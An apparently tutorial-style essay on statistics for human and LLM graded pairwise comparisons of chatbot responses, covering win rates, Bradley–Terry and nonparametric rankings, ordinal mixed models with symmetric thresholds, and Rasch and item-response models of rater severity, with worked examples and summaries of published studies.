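The natural effect size on this view is the probability of superiority, which is the chance that one thing beats another, usually with ties counted as half. For two groups, it is the share of pairs that the first group wins, which is seven out of nine for the imaginary experts. For graded comparisons, it is the win rate. The new model's win rate is 17/24, or 71%, if ties count as half and 75% if they are excluded, so researchers should state which version they report.

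*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a Wilson confidence interval for win rates, which is more reliable near 0% and 100% than the simplest formula. For 15 wins in 20, the interval is 53% to 89%, but it assumes 20 independent comparisons. Averaging the six raters' individual win rates gives 71% again, with a t-based interval of 60% to 82% for new raters on the same four prompts. This is stronger evidence than the mean grade gave, because R4's "much better" for the old model now counts as only one loss.

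Leaderboards have to rank many models at once, and most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score and derives its chance of winning from the gap between scores. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, start instead from μ(x), the probabilities of each outcome for each pair of models on prompt x. The researcher chooses a function F that turns those probabilities into scores, and the estimand is

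θ = E[F(μ(X))],

the average score over prompts. One choice of F is a model's average win rate against all the others (its Borda score). Another, rank centrality, imagines a rater who keeps switching towards preferred models, and scores each model by the share of time spent on it.

Machine learning can predict μ(x) for pairs that nobody judged, but averaging the predictions carries their errors into the ranking. Frauen and colleagues therefore add a correction based on the gap between real votes and predictions, with more weight on pairs that raters seldom saw. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, 95% intervals for the Borda scores contained the true value 94% of the time with the correction and 17% without it. On Chatbot Arena votes covering 32,980 prompts and 20 models, all three types of score mostly agreed with an earlier published ranking, though the Bradley–Terry scores differed from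 it most.

The method allows any number of outcome categories, so it could handle five grades. The researcher would then have to specify the value of a "much better" in F, which at least makes the trade-off visible to readers. The method also assumes that the records for different prompts are independent. That assumption fails when one rater votes on 50 prompts, and the method has no term for raters.

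### Crossed data and small samples

None of the four classic tests can treat both raters and prompts as samples at once. The signed-rank p-value of 0.0625, like the t-test's, applies to new raters judging the same four prompts. Using prompt means as the data would make the result apply to new prompts judged by the same raters, but with only four prompts, the smallest possible two-sided signed-rank p-value is 0.125.

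These tests also leave little room for other variables. A researcher can run separate tests for long and short responses, or for each language, but each test has fewer raters, and with fewer than six non-zero values neither the sign test nor the signed-rank test can reach significance at the 0.05 level. Syiem and Velloso instead recommend ordinal mixed models, which account for the order of the grades and can include several variables.

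## The case for ordinal mixed models

An ordinal mixed model, also called a cumulative link mixed model, is a regression that uses the order of the grades without assuming how far apart they are, and includes random effects for both raters and items. In theory, it suits graded comparisons better than rater averages or the classic rank tests do. It is still rarely used. The 94 HCI papers that Syiem and Velloso reviewed contain only ten analyses with cumulative link models, two of them without random effects.

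### Thresholds on a latent scale

The ordinal model assumes that a rater comparing two responses has an unobservable strength of preference, which can fall anywhere on a continuous latent scale from strongly for the old model to strongly for the new one. Four thresholds divide this scale into five intervals, one for each grade, and the rater's grade depends on the interval in which the preference falls.

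The strength of preference varies from one answer to the next for unmeasured reasons. In the usual version of the model, this variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Fixing the standard deviation at 1 only sets the unit of the preference scale, which has no natural unit because it is unobservable.

For a grade given by rater r to item i, the model is

P(grade ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β − uᵣ − wᵢ),

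where k counts the grades from the bottom, τₖ is the threshold at the top of grade k, β is the new model's average advantage, uᵣ is the rater's personal leaning towards the new model, and wᵢ is the amount by which the item favours it. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The minus signs are there because a larger advantage makes low grades less likely.

Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the advantage is 0.5, and the rater and item are both average, so their effects are zero. The chance of each grade is the chance of that grade or lower, minus the chance of a lower grade.

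| Grade | Threshold above it | Threshold minus advantage | Chance of this grade or lower | Chance of this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (old model much better) | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.341 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.841 | 0.341 |
| +2 (new model much better) | none | none | 1.000 | 0.159 |

The thresholds here are equally spaced to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real analysis, the software estimates them, and the gaps between them can be unequal.

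### Why comparisons need symmetric thresholds

Syiem and Velloso use proportions to explain how the thresholds are estimated. If 10% of answers are in the lowest grade, the first threshold is −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that point. In the invented study, one of the 24 answers is in the lowest grade, five are in the lowest two, nine in the lowest three and 20 in the lowest four. If we ignore raters and prompts, these proportions give thresholds of −1.73, −0.81, −0.32 and 0.97.

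Those four numbers reproduce the data perfectly with an advantage of zero. But if we raise all four by 0.5 and set the advantage to 0.5, every difference τₖ − β stays the same, and so does every probability. The same is true for any other amount. Collecting more answers therefore can't help the researcher distinguish a better new model from raters who set their thresholds low. Standard software handles this by omitting the overall intercept, but in a comparison study that intercept is what the researcher wants to know.

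The problem doesn't arise when people rate single responses, because the same thresholds apply to the ratings of both models' responses and the difference between the models is an ordinary coefficient. In a direct comparison, each rating already records a difference between two responses, so there is no second set of ratings to compare it with.

The usual solution is to make the thresholds symmetric around zero, so that "much better" requires an equally strong preference whether it favors the new model or the old one. The four thresholds are then −b, −a, a and b. Fitted to the 24 invented grades, this gives an advantage of about 0.50 and thresholds of about ±0.24 and ±1.42. The fitted model predicts 0.7, 4.8, 4.1, 10.1 and 4.3 answers in the five grades, and the actual counts are 1, 4, 4, 11 and 4. By these estimates, "slightly better" covers more than twice as much of the latent scale as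 "about the same", but 24 linked answers are too few to make that comparison reliable.

The thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the grade, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They also compared symmetric with free thresholds when training reward models, which score responses so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. Across two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks, the symmetric version had the higher average score in 10 of 12 cases. This suggests that the restriction does little harm, but the evidence is indirect because benchmark scores depend on much besides the thresholds.

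Raters who favour one side of the screen would break the symmetry. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes the standard remedy, an extra intercept like the one that sports statisticians use for home advantage. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* applies it to win-or-lose outcomes, but it carries over to grades. The researcher codes the grades by screen position, leaves the thresholds free, and adds a variable x that is +1 when the new model is on the favoured side of the coding and −1 when it is on the other:

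P(grade ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − βx).

The advantage now changes sign when the models swap sides, while the thresholds stay the same, so we can estimate the two separately. This only works if each model appears on both sides, which is another reason to randomise the order.

### Bradley–Terry as a special case

With two grades there is only one threshold, and symmetry puts it at zero. The chance that the new model wins is then Φ(β). If the latent variation follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, the chance becomes

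P(new model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)), with β = s_new − s_old.

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with s_new and s_old as the two models' scores. The normal version is older and dates from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. With a third grade for ties, the logistic version is Rao and Kupper's 1967 model.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) credits Alan Agresti with the extension to any number of grades. In 1992 he adapted two existing models for ordered categories to paired comparisons: the cumulative model and one that uses the odds between neighbouring grades. Cattelan notes that the second model's coefficients are easier to interpret, though it has no single latent scale. In 1997 Ulf Böckenholt and William Dillon applied a five-grade model to taste tests of drinks and to preferences between cigarette brands, data with much the same structure as graded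 chatbot comparisons.

An example in the review shows how well so few numbers can describe a set of comparisons. Students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs and could state no preference. The model gave London a score of 0.998 and Paris 0.566, with thresholds at ±0.153. These values imply that 61% of students prefer London, 28% prefer Paris and 11% have no preference. The actual shares among 303 students were 61%, 30% and 9%. However, the fit treats each student's comparisons as independent, so its standard errors have the same weakness as those of the pooled t-test.

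Graded judgments also address a criticism of Bradley–Terry scores. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that these scores infer how much better a response is from how often people choose it, so a trivial improvement and a vital one get the same score if people choose both equally often. If everyone marks one response "slightly better" and another "much better", the two have the same win rate, but a graded model can separate them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) notes that when researchers reduce the scale to wins and losses, discarding the ties loses samples and merging "better" with "slightly better" loses information.

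### Random intercepts and slopes

The model assumes that raters' leanings follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and it estimates only the variance of that distribution, σᵤ², instead of a separate free parameter for each rater. It treats items the same way, with variance σ_w². Recruiting a hundred more raters adds no parameters, and a rater who gave only three answers has little influence on the result.

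A random intercept shifts all of one person's answers by the same amount. When comparisons are coded so that higher values favour the new model, that shift represents how much the person leans towards the new model. In ratings of single responses, it represents how generous the person is overall, which affects both models equally. Representing a leaning towards one model in these ratings requires a random slope, which lets a variable's effect differ between people. Here, the variable records which model wrote the response. Comparisons coded by screen position also need a random slope, because the intercept represents a rater's habit of favouring one side. A study that varied response length could add another slope for differences in how much raters care about length. Statisticians disagree about how many slopes to include.

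Random effects can make a result weaker or stronger, and *Analysis of sensory ratings data with cumulative link models* (Christensen and Brockhoff, 2013) gives an example of each. In one, 54 people in New York and 50 in San Francisco each rated six samples of a product on a five-point liking scale. An ordinal model that ignored who gave which rating found a difference between the cities, with a p-value of 0.035. Adding random effects for people raised the p-value to 0.35. People varied widely in how much they liked the product (estimated standard deviation 0.94 on the latent scale), and each person belonged to only one city, so a few people in New York who especially liked the product could have produced the difference.

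In the other example, 25 people each rated four concordant and four discordant pairs of products on a three-point scale for how different the two products were. Adding random effects lowered the p-value from 0.030 to 0.016. Everyone rated both kinds of pair, so the model could account for each person's general tendency to see differences. A simpler correction that only inflated the standard errors gave a p-value of 0.114 because it treated those tendencies as noise.

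Each rater's leaning adds directly to the average advantage in a graded comparison study, so differences between raters make that average less certain. The leaning largely cancels in a contrast between two types of prompt that every rater saw, although differences between prompts still matter. Compared with a model that ignores raters, a mixed model can therefore give a less precise estimate of the average advantage and a more precise estimate of the contrast.

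### From coefficients back to probabilities

An advantage of 0.5 is half a standard deviation of the latent variation, which will mean little to most readers. Putting it back into the formula makes it meaningful. Suppose that the standard deviation is 0.6 for raters' leanings and 0.8 for item effects, and that the thresholds and advantage are the same as in the first example.

| Case | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
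|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater, average prompt | 0.023 | 0.136 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.159 |
| Rater one standard deviation keener on the new model | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.219 | 0.381 | 0.345 |
| Prompt one standard deviation worse for the new model | 0.115 | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.176 | 0.036 |
| All raters and all prompts | 0.079 | 0.161 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.240 |

The last row isn't the same as the first. Keen raters and favourable prompts produce extra answers at the top of the scale, unfavourable ones produce extra answers at the bottom, and they don't cancel. To get the last row, we divide the thresholds and the advantage by

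√(1 + σᵤ² + σ_w²),

which here is √2, and apply the formula again. The chance that the old model wins a comparison rises from 16% to 24%. A paper that reports the first row as the expected share of users who prefer the old model will be wrong by that much.

Christensen and Brockhoff found a clear example of this in the liking data. The top grade, "like very much", was the most common answer overall, at 43%, but the average person was more likely to choose the fourth grade (52%) than the fifth (39%). Part of the group had used the top grade for almost everything. For someone at the 95th percentile of liking, the estimated probability of choosing it was 92%.

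The link function connects probabilities to the latent scale. A normal distribution gives the probit link, and a logistic distribution gives the logit link. Logit coefficients are roughly 1.8 times as large as probit coefficients because the standard logistic distribution is wider, so readers need to know the link to compare coefficients between papers. The choice of link rarely changes the result of a test, and only very large datasets can show which link fits better.

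The logit link has the advantage that e raised to the coefficient is an odds ratio. In a virtual-reality study that Syiem and Velloso reanalysed, one way of learning a task had a coefficient for physical demand of −0.675 with the probit link and −1.195 with the logit link. Since e^(−1.195) is 0.30, the odds of a rating above any given point were 70% lower than in the reference condition. Syiem and Velloso suggest describing this as "70% less likely", but the probability falls by a smaller percentage than the odds. A probability of 50%, for example, would fall to 23%, a drop of just over half. Reporting the predicted share of ratings at each grade avoids this confusion.

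### Fitting the model

Frequentist software finds the thresholds, coefficients and variances that make the observed grades most probable. This requires averaging over all possible values of the unknown rater and item effects, and the integral has no exact solution. The Laplace approximation replaces the function being integrated with a normal curve around its peak, which is fast and usually accurate enough. Adaptive quadrature adds up the function's height at selected points, and five or ten points often give an almost exact answer.

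Rune Christensen's free R package, ordinal, offers both quadrature and the Laplace approximation, but when Christensen and Brockhoff described it, quadrature worked only with a single random effect. Analysts with crossed raters and items had to use the Laplace approximation. Christensen and Brockhoff also warn that the usual p-value for whether raters differ at all is twice as large as it should be, because a variance can't be negative.

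Bayesian software, such as the R package brms, starts from prior distributions for all unknown quantities and updates them with the data. It produces many sets of plausible parameter values. To get an interval for the share of users who prefer the new model, the researcher computes that share for each set and takes the middle 95% of the results. The same method gives intervals for a mean grade or a win rate, so researchers can report results without the latent scale to readers who dislike it.

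### The model in alignment research

An early use in alignment comes from DeepMind. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements that a small group of people could endorse. Participants in the UK wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and then rated their agreement with each candidate statement on a seven-point scale. Each person rated all the statements twice, first in random order and then in a new order.

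Participants rated statements individually instead of comparing them directly, so the model didn't need symmetric thresholds. The difference between systems comes from the gap between their ratings. The model had random intercepts for participants and questions, and random slopes for the system that wrote the statement, since some people or questions might suit one system better than another.

The full system wrote 16 statements and picked the one with the highest predicted agreement across the group. The team compared this system with the same fine-tuned model without the selection step, and with an untuned model prompted with either three examples or none. The coefficients below have their standard errors in brackets.

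| Comparison | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system over fine-tuned model alone | 0.12 (0.047) | 0.26 (0.071) |
| Fine-tuned model over prompt with examples | 0.40 (0.055) | 0.35 (0.071) |
| Prompt with examples over prompt without | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.17 (0.089) |

The top two rows are statistically significant for both sets of topics, and the bottom row is significant for neither. The paper gives a z-value of 1.4 for the bottom row on new topics, but 0.17 / 0.089 is 1.9. The p-value would then be about 0.06 instead of the printed 0.16, which is still above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

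The paper calls the regression logistic, so the coefficients are presumably on the logit scale. If so, the selection step would raise a person's chance of rating a statement above a given point from 50% to 53% on familiar topics, and fine-tuning would raise it from 50% to 60%. These shifts are modest next to the win rates of over 70% that Bakker and colleagues report against the prompted models, but the win rates should be more extreme because they compare a group's average ratings and leave out ties.

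The regression has no random effect for the individual statement, although four or five people each rated the same statement twice. If both ratings went into the regression as separate answers, it treated the second as new information when it mostly repeated the first. The slopes for participants and questions account for some of the dependence between ratings but not all of it, so the standard errors are probably too small. The result most vulnerable to this problem is the estimate of 0.12 for the selection step (p = 0.011), though the larger estimate from different participants and new topics makes it more believable.

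Other studies have used parts of this approach. In *Thought Flow Nets* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2021), 55 crowd workers used three versions of a question-answering system and rated how helpful and understandable the system was after each question. Schuff and colleagues analyzed the ratings using ordinal mixed models with random effects for workers and questions. They tested the effect of system version by comparing the fit of each model with and without it. Here too, workers rated one system at a time.

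Afsharrad and colleagues did apply the cumulative formula to direct graded comparisons, from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They used it to train reward models, with the thresholds replacing the margins that developers otherwise pick by hand for each grade. On 448 unseen comparisons with seven levels, the trained model predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Fitting thresholds to conventionally trained reward models after training gave at best 16% and 49%. But their model has no rater effects, so it couldn't give a valid standard error for a claim about raters in general. None of these three studies combines direct comparisons with random effects for both raters and items, which is what the invented study would need.

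### One shift for the whole scale

The ordinal model moves all the thresholds by the same amount when the advantage changes. With a logit link, this is the proportional-odds assumption, under which a change in the advantage multiplies the odds of at least a tie and the odds of "much better" by the same factor. Real differences might not follow this assumption. For example, the new model might be slightly better on two thirds of prompts and much worse on the rest. Shifting a single normal curve over symmetric thresholds cannot produce that pattern, and a single estimated advantage would hide the failures.

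A mean grade would hide them too, so this is a weak reason to go back to a t-test. The ordinal model at least makes the misfit easy to find. The analyst can compare the predicted counts with the actual ones, as with the 24 invented grades, or use a formal check called the Brant test. The analyst can also fit a larger model, in which a variable has a different effect at each threshold or changes the spread of the latent distribution, and see whether it fits better. Christensen and Brockhoff caution against taking such tests too literally. In a small study, a test may lack the power to detect a bad fit, and in a very large one it will reject models that are close enough to be useful. Simulations are needed to find out whether the ordinal model leads to different conclusions from a linear one.

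### Unused grades and models that won't converge

Raters often leave part of a scale unused. In another study that Syiem and Velloso reanalysed, 30 people rated physical demand from 0 to 10 but used only eight of the 11 grades, so the software estimated seven thresholds instead of ten. This didn't harm the comparison between conditions, but the fitted model can't give a probability for a grade that nobody chose.

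The problem is worse when every grade favours the same model, because the fit then keeps improving as the estimated advantage grows, and the estimate becomes infinite. Similarly, Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a reward model puts every training example in the right interval, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by a larger number always improves the fit. They penalise large thresholds to prevent this. Cattelan describes similar penalties for tournaments in which one player wins every match. In a small study, the analyst can also merge neighbouring grades on both sides of the scale, which keeps the thresholds symmetric but loses some information about strength of preference.

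Random slopes make the model harder to fit. With four systems to compare, the structure that Bakker and colleagues chose has ten variances and correlations for participants and another ten for questions. They had 530 participants for the familiar topics. Six raters and four prompts would be far too few to estimate so many parameters, and the software would probably stop with a warning or return a variance of zero. Scales with very many grades, such as a slider from 0 to 100, can also keep the model from converging.

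### How much the priors matter

Bayesian fitting avoids most of these breakdowns because the priors keep estimates away from infinity and from zero. Critics object that the results then depend on the priors. The priors have little effect when there are hundreds of raters and prompts, but they can matter more in the many alignment studies that have only a handful of prompts.

Four values from a normal distribution give only a rough estimate of its standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. If the invented study is to support a claim about new prompts, the uncertainty in the advantage depends heavily on how much prompts vary, which the data barely constrain. The interval for the advantage will therefore be much wider under a prior that allows large variation than under one that favours small variation. A frequentist fit needs no prior, but it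 usually treats the estimated variance as if it were known, which makes its intervals too narrow when there are few prompts. A Bayesian analyst can at least refit the model with two or three reasonable priors and publish all the results.

Even priors that look flat involve assumptions. Syiem and Velloso mention a default that centres the thresholds so that all grades are equally likely before seeing the data. This may be a poor guess when comparing two similar models, since most answers will be near the middle. But there is usually plenty of data to estimate the thresholds, so their prior matters much less than the prior on the variation between prompts.

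### Raters who use the scale differently

The basic model gives each rater one shift, which can describe someone who leans towards the new model but not someone who avoids "much better" whichever model they prefer. That person's thresholds are further apart than other raters'. Afsharrad and colleagues found that moving all their training labels by one level barely affected benchmark scores, because the estimated thresholds absorbed the change. Thresholds can likewise absorb a habit that all raters share, but one set of thresholds can't fit habits that differ between raters.

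Böckenholt and Dillon had already noticed in their taste tests that some people use only part of the scale. They sorted consumers into groups with different thresholds, and in 2001 Böckenholt allowed the thresholds to vary randomly from person to person.

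## The case for item response models of raters

Thresholds that vary from person to person describe how each rater uses the scale. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have built a family of models, called item response theory (IRT), around this idea. They treat the rater as part of the measuring instrument, which can read consistently a little high or low. If researchers can estimate how far off each rater is, they can correct for it.

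*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two rater habits that may need correcting. A severe rater grades lower than other raters regardless of the response, and a rater who shows "centrality" keeps grades near the middle of the scale. Testing companies train large pools of career graders, and some research has found few large rater effects among them. AI companies often hire smaller, less trained pools for short projects, so a few unusual raters can shift the results.

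### The many-facet Rasch model

The best-known model of raters is John Linacre's many-facet Rasch model of 1989. It extends Georg Rasch's model for exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. For one rater answering one question about one object, such as a chatbot's response, the many-facet version is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

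where Pₖ is the probability of grade k. The quality of the object is θ, and δ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hard it is to get a high grade on it. The rater's severity is α, and τₖ is the threshold between grade k − 1 and grade k. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of each step up the scale by 2.72.

Suppose a response has a quality of 1.0, the question has a difficulty of 0.2, and the thresholds on a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a rater with a severity of 0.3, the log-odds of the four steps are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The table shows the resulting chance of each grade for this rater and for one who is one logit more severe.

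| Rater's severity | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.132 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.132 | 3.46 |
| 1.3 | 0.132 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.132 | 0.018 | 2.54 |

The response is the same in both rows, but its expected grade differs by almost a full point.

Correcting for rater severity can change the ranking when different people judged different responses, but not when every rater grades every response. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the correction to data from OpenAI's early work on RLHF, where different raters had judged different summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources on four seven-point questions, and many summaries had only one rater. By raw averages, the best AI model was T5, and the best model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with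 human feedback led the ranking, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. One of those two models had received many of its grades from a rater who was severe and reluctant to use the ends of the scale.

The new ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each source separately. Each fit has its own zero point, so part of the change in ranking may come from differences between the zero points. The researchers could not estimate a joint model with a term for the source, and they call their analysis a proof of concept.

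### Overlap with mixed models

With two grades, the many-facet Rasch model is a logistic regression with separate effects for objects, questions and raters. If the analyst treats the object and rater effects as draws from normal distributions, it is a logistic mixed model with crossed random effects. With more grades, the Rasch model differs slightly from the cumulative mixed model, because it uses the odds between neighbouring grades while the cumulative model uses the odds of being at or below a grade.

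A bigger difference in practice is whether analysts treat raters as fixed or random effects. Facets, the program many Rasch analysts use, estimates a separate severity for each rater, without assuming that severities follow a particular distribution. This corrects the grades these raters gave, but a claim about raters in general still needs random effects.

### Raters with different discrimination

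The Rasch model lets raters differ in severity but assumes that all of them respond equally strongly to differences in quality. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model, from the late 1960s, drops that assumption. In a version for raters,

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ))),

where bₖ is the threshold for reaching grade k and a is the rater's discrimination. If a response is one unit above a threshold, a rater with a discrimination of 2 puts it above that threshold 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, this falls to 62%. At zero, the grades have nothing to do with quality.

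Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied this model to language models that grade text and images. They gave each language model the same grading instructions in four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They let each version have its own discrimination and thresholds but kept the quality of the graded material the same across versions. They rejected the partial credit model, a Rasch-type alternative, because it would have forced the same discrimination on every version.

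Rasch analysts want that restriction because it makes the gap in log-odds between two objects the same for every rater. If we subtract the Rasch equations for two objects that the same rater graded on the same question, the severity, difficulty and threshold cancel, leaving θ₁ − θ₂. In a model with discrimination, the gap is a(θ₁ − θ₂), which depends on the rater.

### Changing the data or changing the model

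IRT analysts disagree about what to do when a model fits badly. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) states the Rasch position that the data must fit the model. On this view, bad fit indicates a problem with the questions, the raters or the idea being measured, and the analyst should fix that problem instead of adding parameters. Others would add a discrimination parameter for each rater and continue the analysis.

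The Rasch rule makes practical sense when raters understand a question in two different ways, because an extra parameter may improve the fit without making the question any clearer. But the rule can also lead analysts to discard raters. A rater may fit badly because of carelessness or because of a consistent minority view, and removing those with a minority view changes whose opinions the study describes. A researcher with a finished dataset also can't retrain raters or rewrite questions, as an exam board can before its next exam, and is usually better off with a model that describes the raters as they are.

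Misfit can be useful under either approach. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet models to grades from eight people and 17 language models for the same 1,600 news summaries. The correlation between the two groups was 0.37 for estimated quality but only 0.15 for the average size of the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted grades. With just the three human experts and the seven largest language models, the rank correlations were 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for residuals.

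Some of that difference must be noise, since an average of three or eight residuals is a rough measure of how hard a summary is to judge. The pattern by question is harder to attribute to noise. For factual consistency with the source, 75% of summaries were hard for the language models and 51% for people, where "hard" means residuals above the group's own median. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A researcher could use this pattern to decide which grades a person should check.

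### The hate speech corpus

The largest test of Rasch methods on this kind of data is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) recruited 11,143 American crowd workers to judge 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker answered ten questions per comment, ranging from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. A many-facet model combined the answers into one score per comment and one severity per worker. The estimated reliability was 94% for both, so measurement error accounted for about 6% of the variation in the estimates.

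Kennedy and colleagues argue that each rater needs to be consistent, but that raters don't need to agree with one another. Under the model, a severe rater and a lenient one should give different answers about the same comment.

In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models the same questions, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. A scale built from the models' answers about 5,990 comments ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The thresholds rose from each grade to the next, as they should, on four of the ten questions, including sentiment and respect, but were in no clear order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

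Disordered thresholds mean that some grade is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment, not that raters put the grades in the wrong order. Suppose a three-grade question has thresholds of 1 and −1. A comment exactly in the middle of the scale then has a 42% chance of the lowest grade, a 42% chance of the highest and only a 16% chance of the middle one.

The nine models still agreed with one another about violence. On a smaller set of 70 comments, Krippendorff's alpha for that question was 0.758 among the models and 0.697 among people. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If all the models jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same comments, agreement will be high and the middle grades will add very little information. A high alpha therefore can't show that raters distinguish all five grades on a five-point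 scale.

Disordered thresholds are less clearly a fault in the ratings. Thresholds in a cumulative or graded response model are always in order, because they are defined by the chance of reaching at least a given grade. In such a model, the same answers would produce very narrow middle grades. Rasch analysts would merge those grades, and the human version of the hate speech scale had already reduced the violence and genocide questions to two grades each. Another analyst could keep all five grades and lose only some simplicity.

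Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the language models on the human scale. All nine were less severe than the median person, which on this scale means they were more likely to call a comment hateful. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52. But a model's overall severity doesn't show how its judgments differ between questions. All nine models were more likely than their overall severity predicts to call a comment hate speech, and most were less likely to call it dehumanising, violent or genocidal. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people called it genocidal, compared with 11% of models.

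Severity also depended on the order of the questions. Asking them in reverse made most models more severe, and the change was statistically significant for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, reversing the order nearly halved the odds of each step up the scale. A correction estimated with one version of a questionnaire may therefore be wrong for another.

### Language models as essay markers

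A second study from the same month, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), preregistered its hypotheses and had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant shift, so it can't distinguish a lenient marker from a severe one.

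Human markers seem to vary much less. In a second set of essays, written in English, two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the language models spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the models' standard deviation was still about 8 to 15 times as large.

Two of the preregistered predictions failed. One was that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107, so the study can't rule out small effects. The other was that updates would change a model's severity without changing its agreement with people. All five updates changed severity, by as much as 133 points, but four also clearly changed agreement.

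Severity explains only part of the error. When Sunkavalli used human scores for 100 essays to correct each model's average, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which a single correction per rater cannot remove. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them more stable but no closer to the human scores.

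The Rasch model fitted these essays badly. Infit, a common fit statistic, should be close to 1 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Values below 1 mean that the scores varied less than the Rasch model predicts, probably because each language model gave five scores for an essay in one reply and those scores tended to rise and fall together. Sunkavalli kept the Rasch model only as a "descriptive projection" and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages. Both methods put the language models in the same order, which is reassuring but also suggests that the Rasch model adds little in a complete design like this one.

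### Leniency cancels in comparisons

A shift of 219 points would matter much less if the raters had compared essays in pairs. Thurstone noticed this in the 1920s with samples of handwriting. A judge in a generous mood sees both samples as better than usual, so the mood has little effect on which one the judge prefers.

Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, worked this out formally. Let s_A and s_B be the quality of two responses, T the rater's severity, and e_A and e_B random errors. The rater's impressions are

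A: s_A − T + e_A

B: s_B − T + e_B

and the difference between them is (s_A − s_B) + (e_A − e_B). Severity has gone, and nobody had to estimate it or assume anything about its distribution.

The Rasch model for separate ratings leads to the same place. Suppose a rater passes or fails each response separately, and we keep only the cases where exactly one passes. The chance that it was A is

e^(s_A − T) / (e^(s_A − T) + e^(s_B − T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))),

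which is the Bradley–Terry model. With separate ratings the statistics remove the severity, and with comparisons the experiment does. British exam researchers have used comparisons since the 1990s partly for this reason. As Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains, judges can disagree about how good the exam scripts are as long as they can say which of two is better.

The cancellation works only if the rater is equally severe towards both responses. Andrich set aside cases where a person particularly likes one of the objects, as with tastes in food, because he thought they were less likely with test questions. Such cases are normal in preference studies, and R3's high grades for the new model in the invented data may be an example.

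Apart from such leanings, raters can still differ in three ways. If higher grades favour response A, which is on the left, a Rasch-style model for one rater's comparisons is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = a(s_A − s_B) + c − τₖ.

Here c is the rater's bias towards the left side, a is discrimination, and the distance between the thresholds sets the width of the "about the same" band. Randomising the positions stops side bias from favouring either model on average, though the bias still adds noise.

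The width of the tie band can change a rater's mean grade even when raters see the responses the same way. Suppose the grades are −1 (B is better), 0 (a tie) and 1 (A is better), a(s_A − s_B) is 0.5, and there is no side bias. A rater with thresholds at −1 and 1 calls a tie 55% of the time and has a mean grade of 0.21. A rater with both thresholds at zero calls a tie 31% of the time and has a mean grade of 0.32. In this model both raters choose A 2.7 times as often as B, so a win rate that excludes ties would be the same for both.

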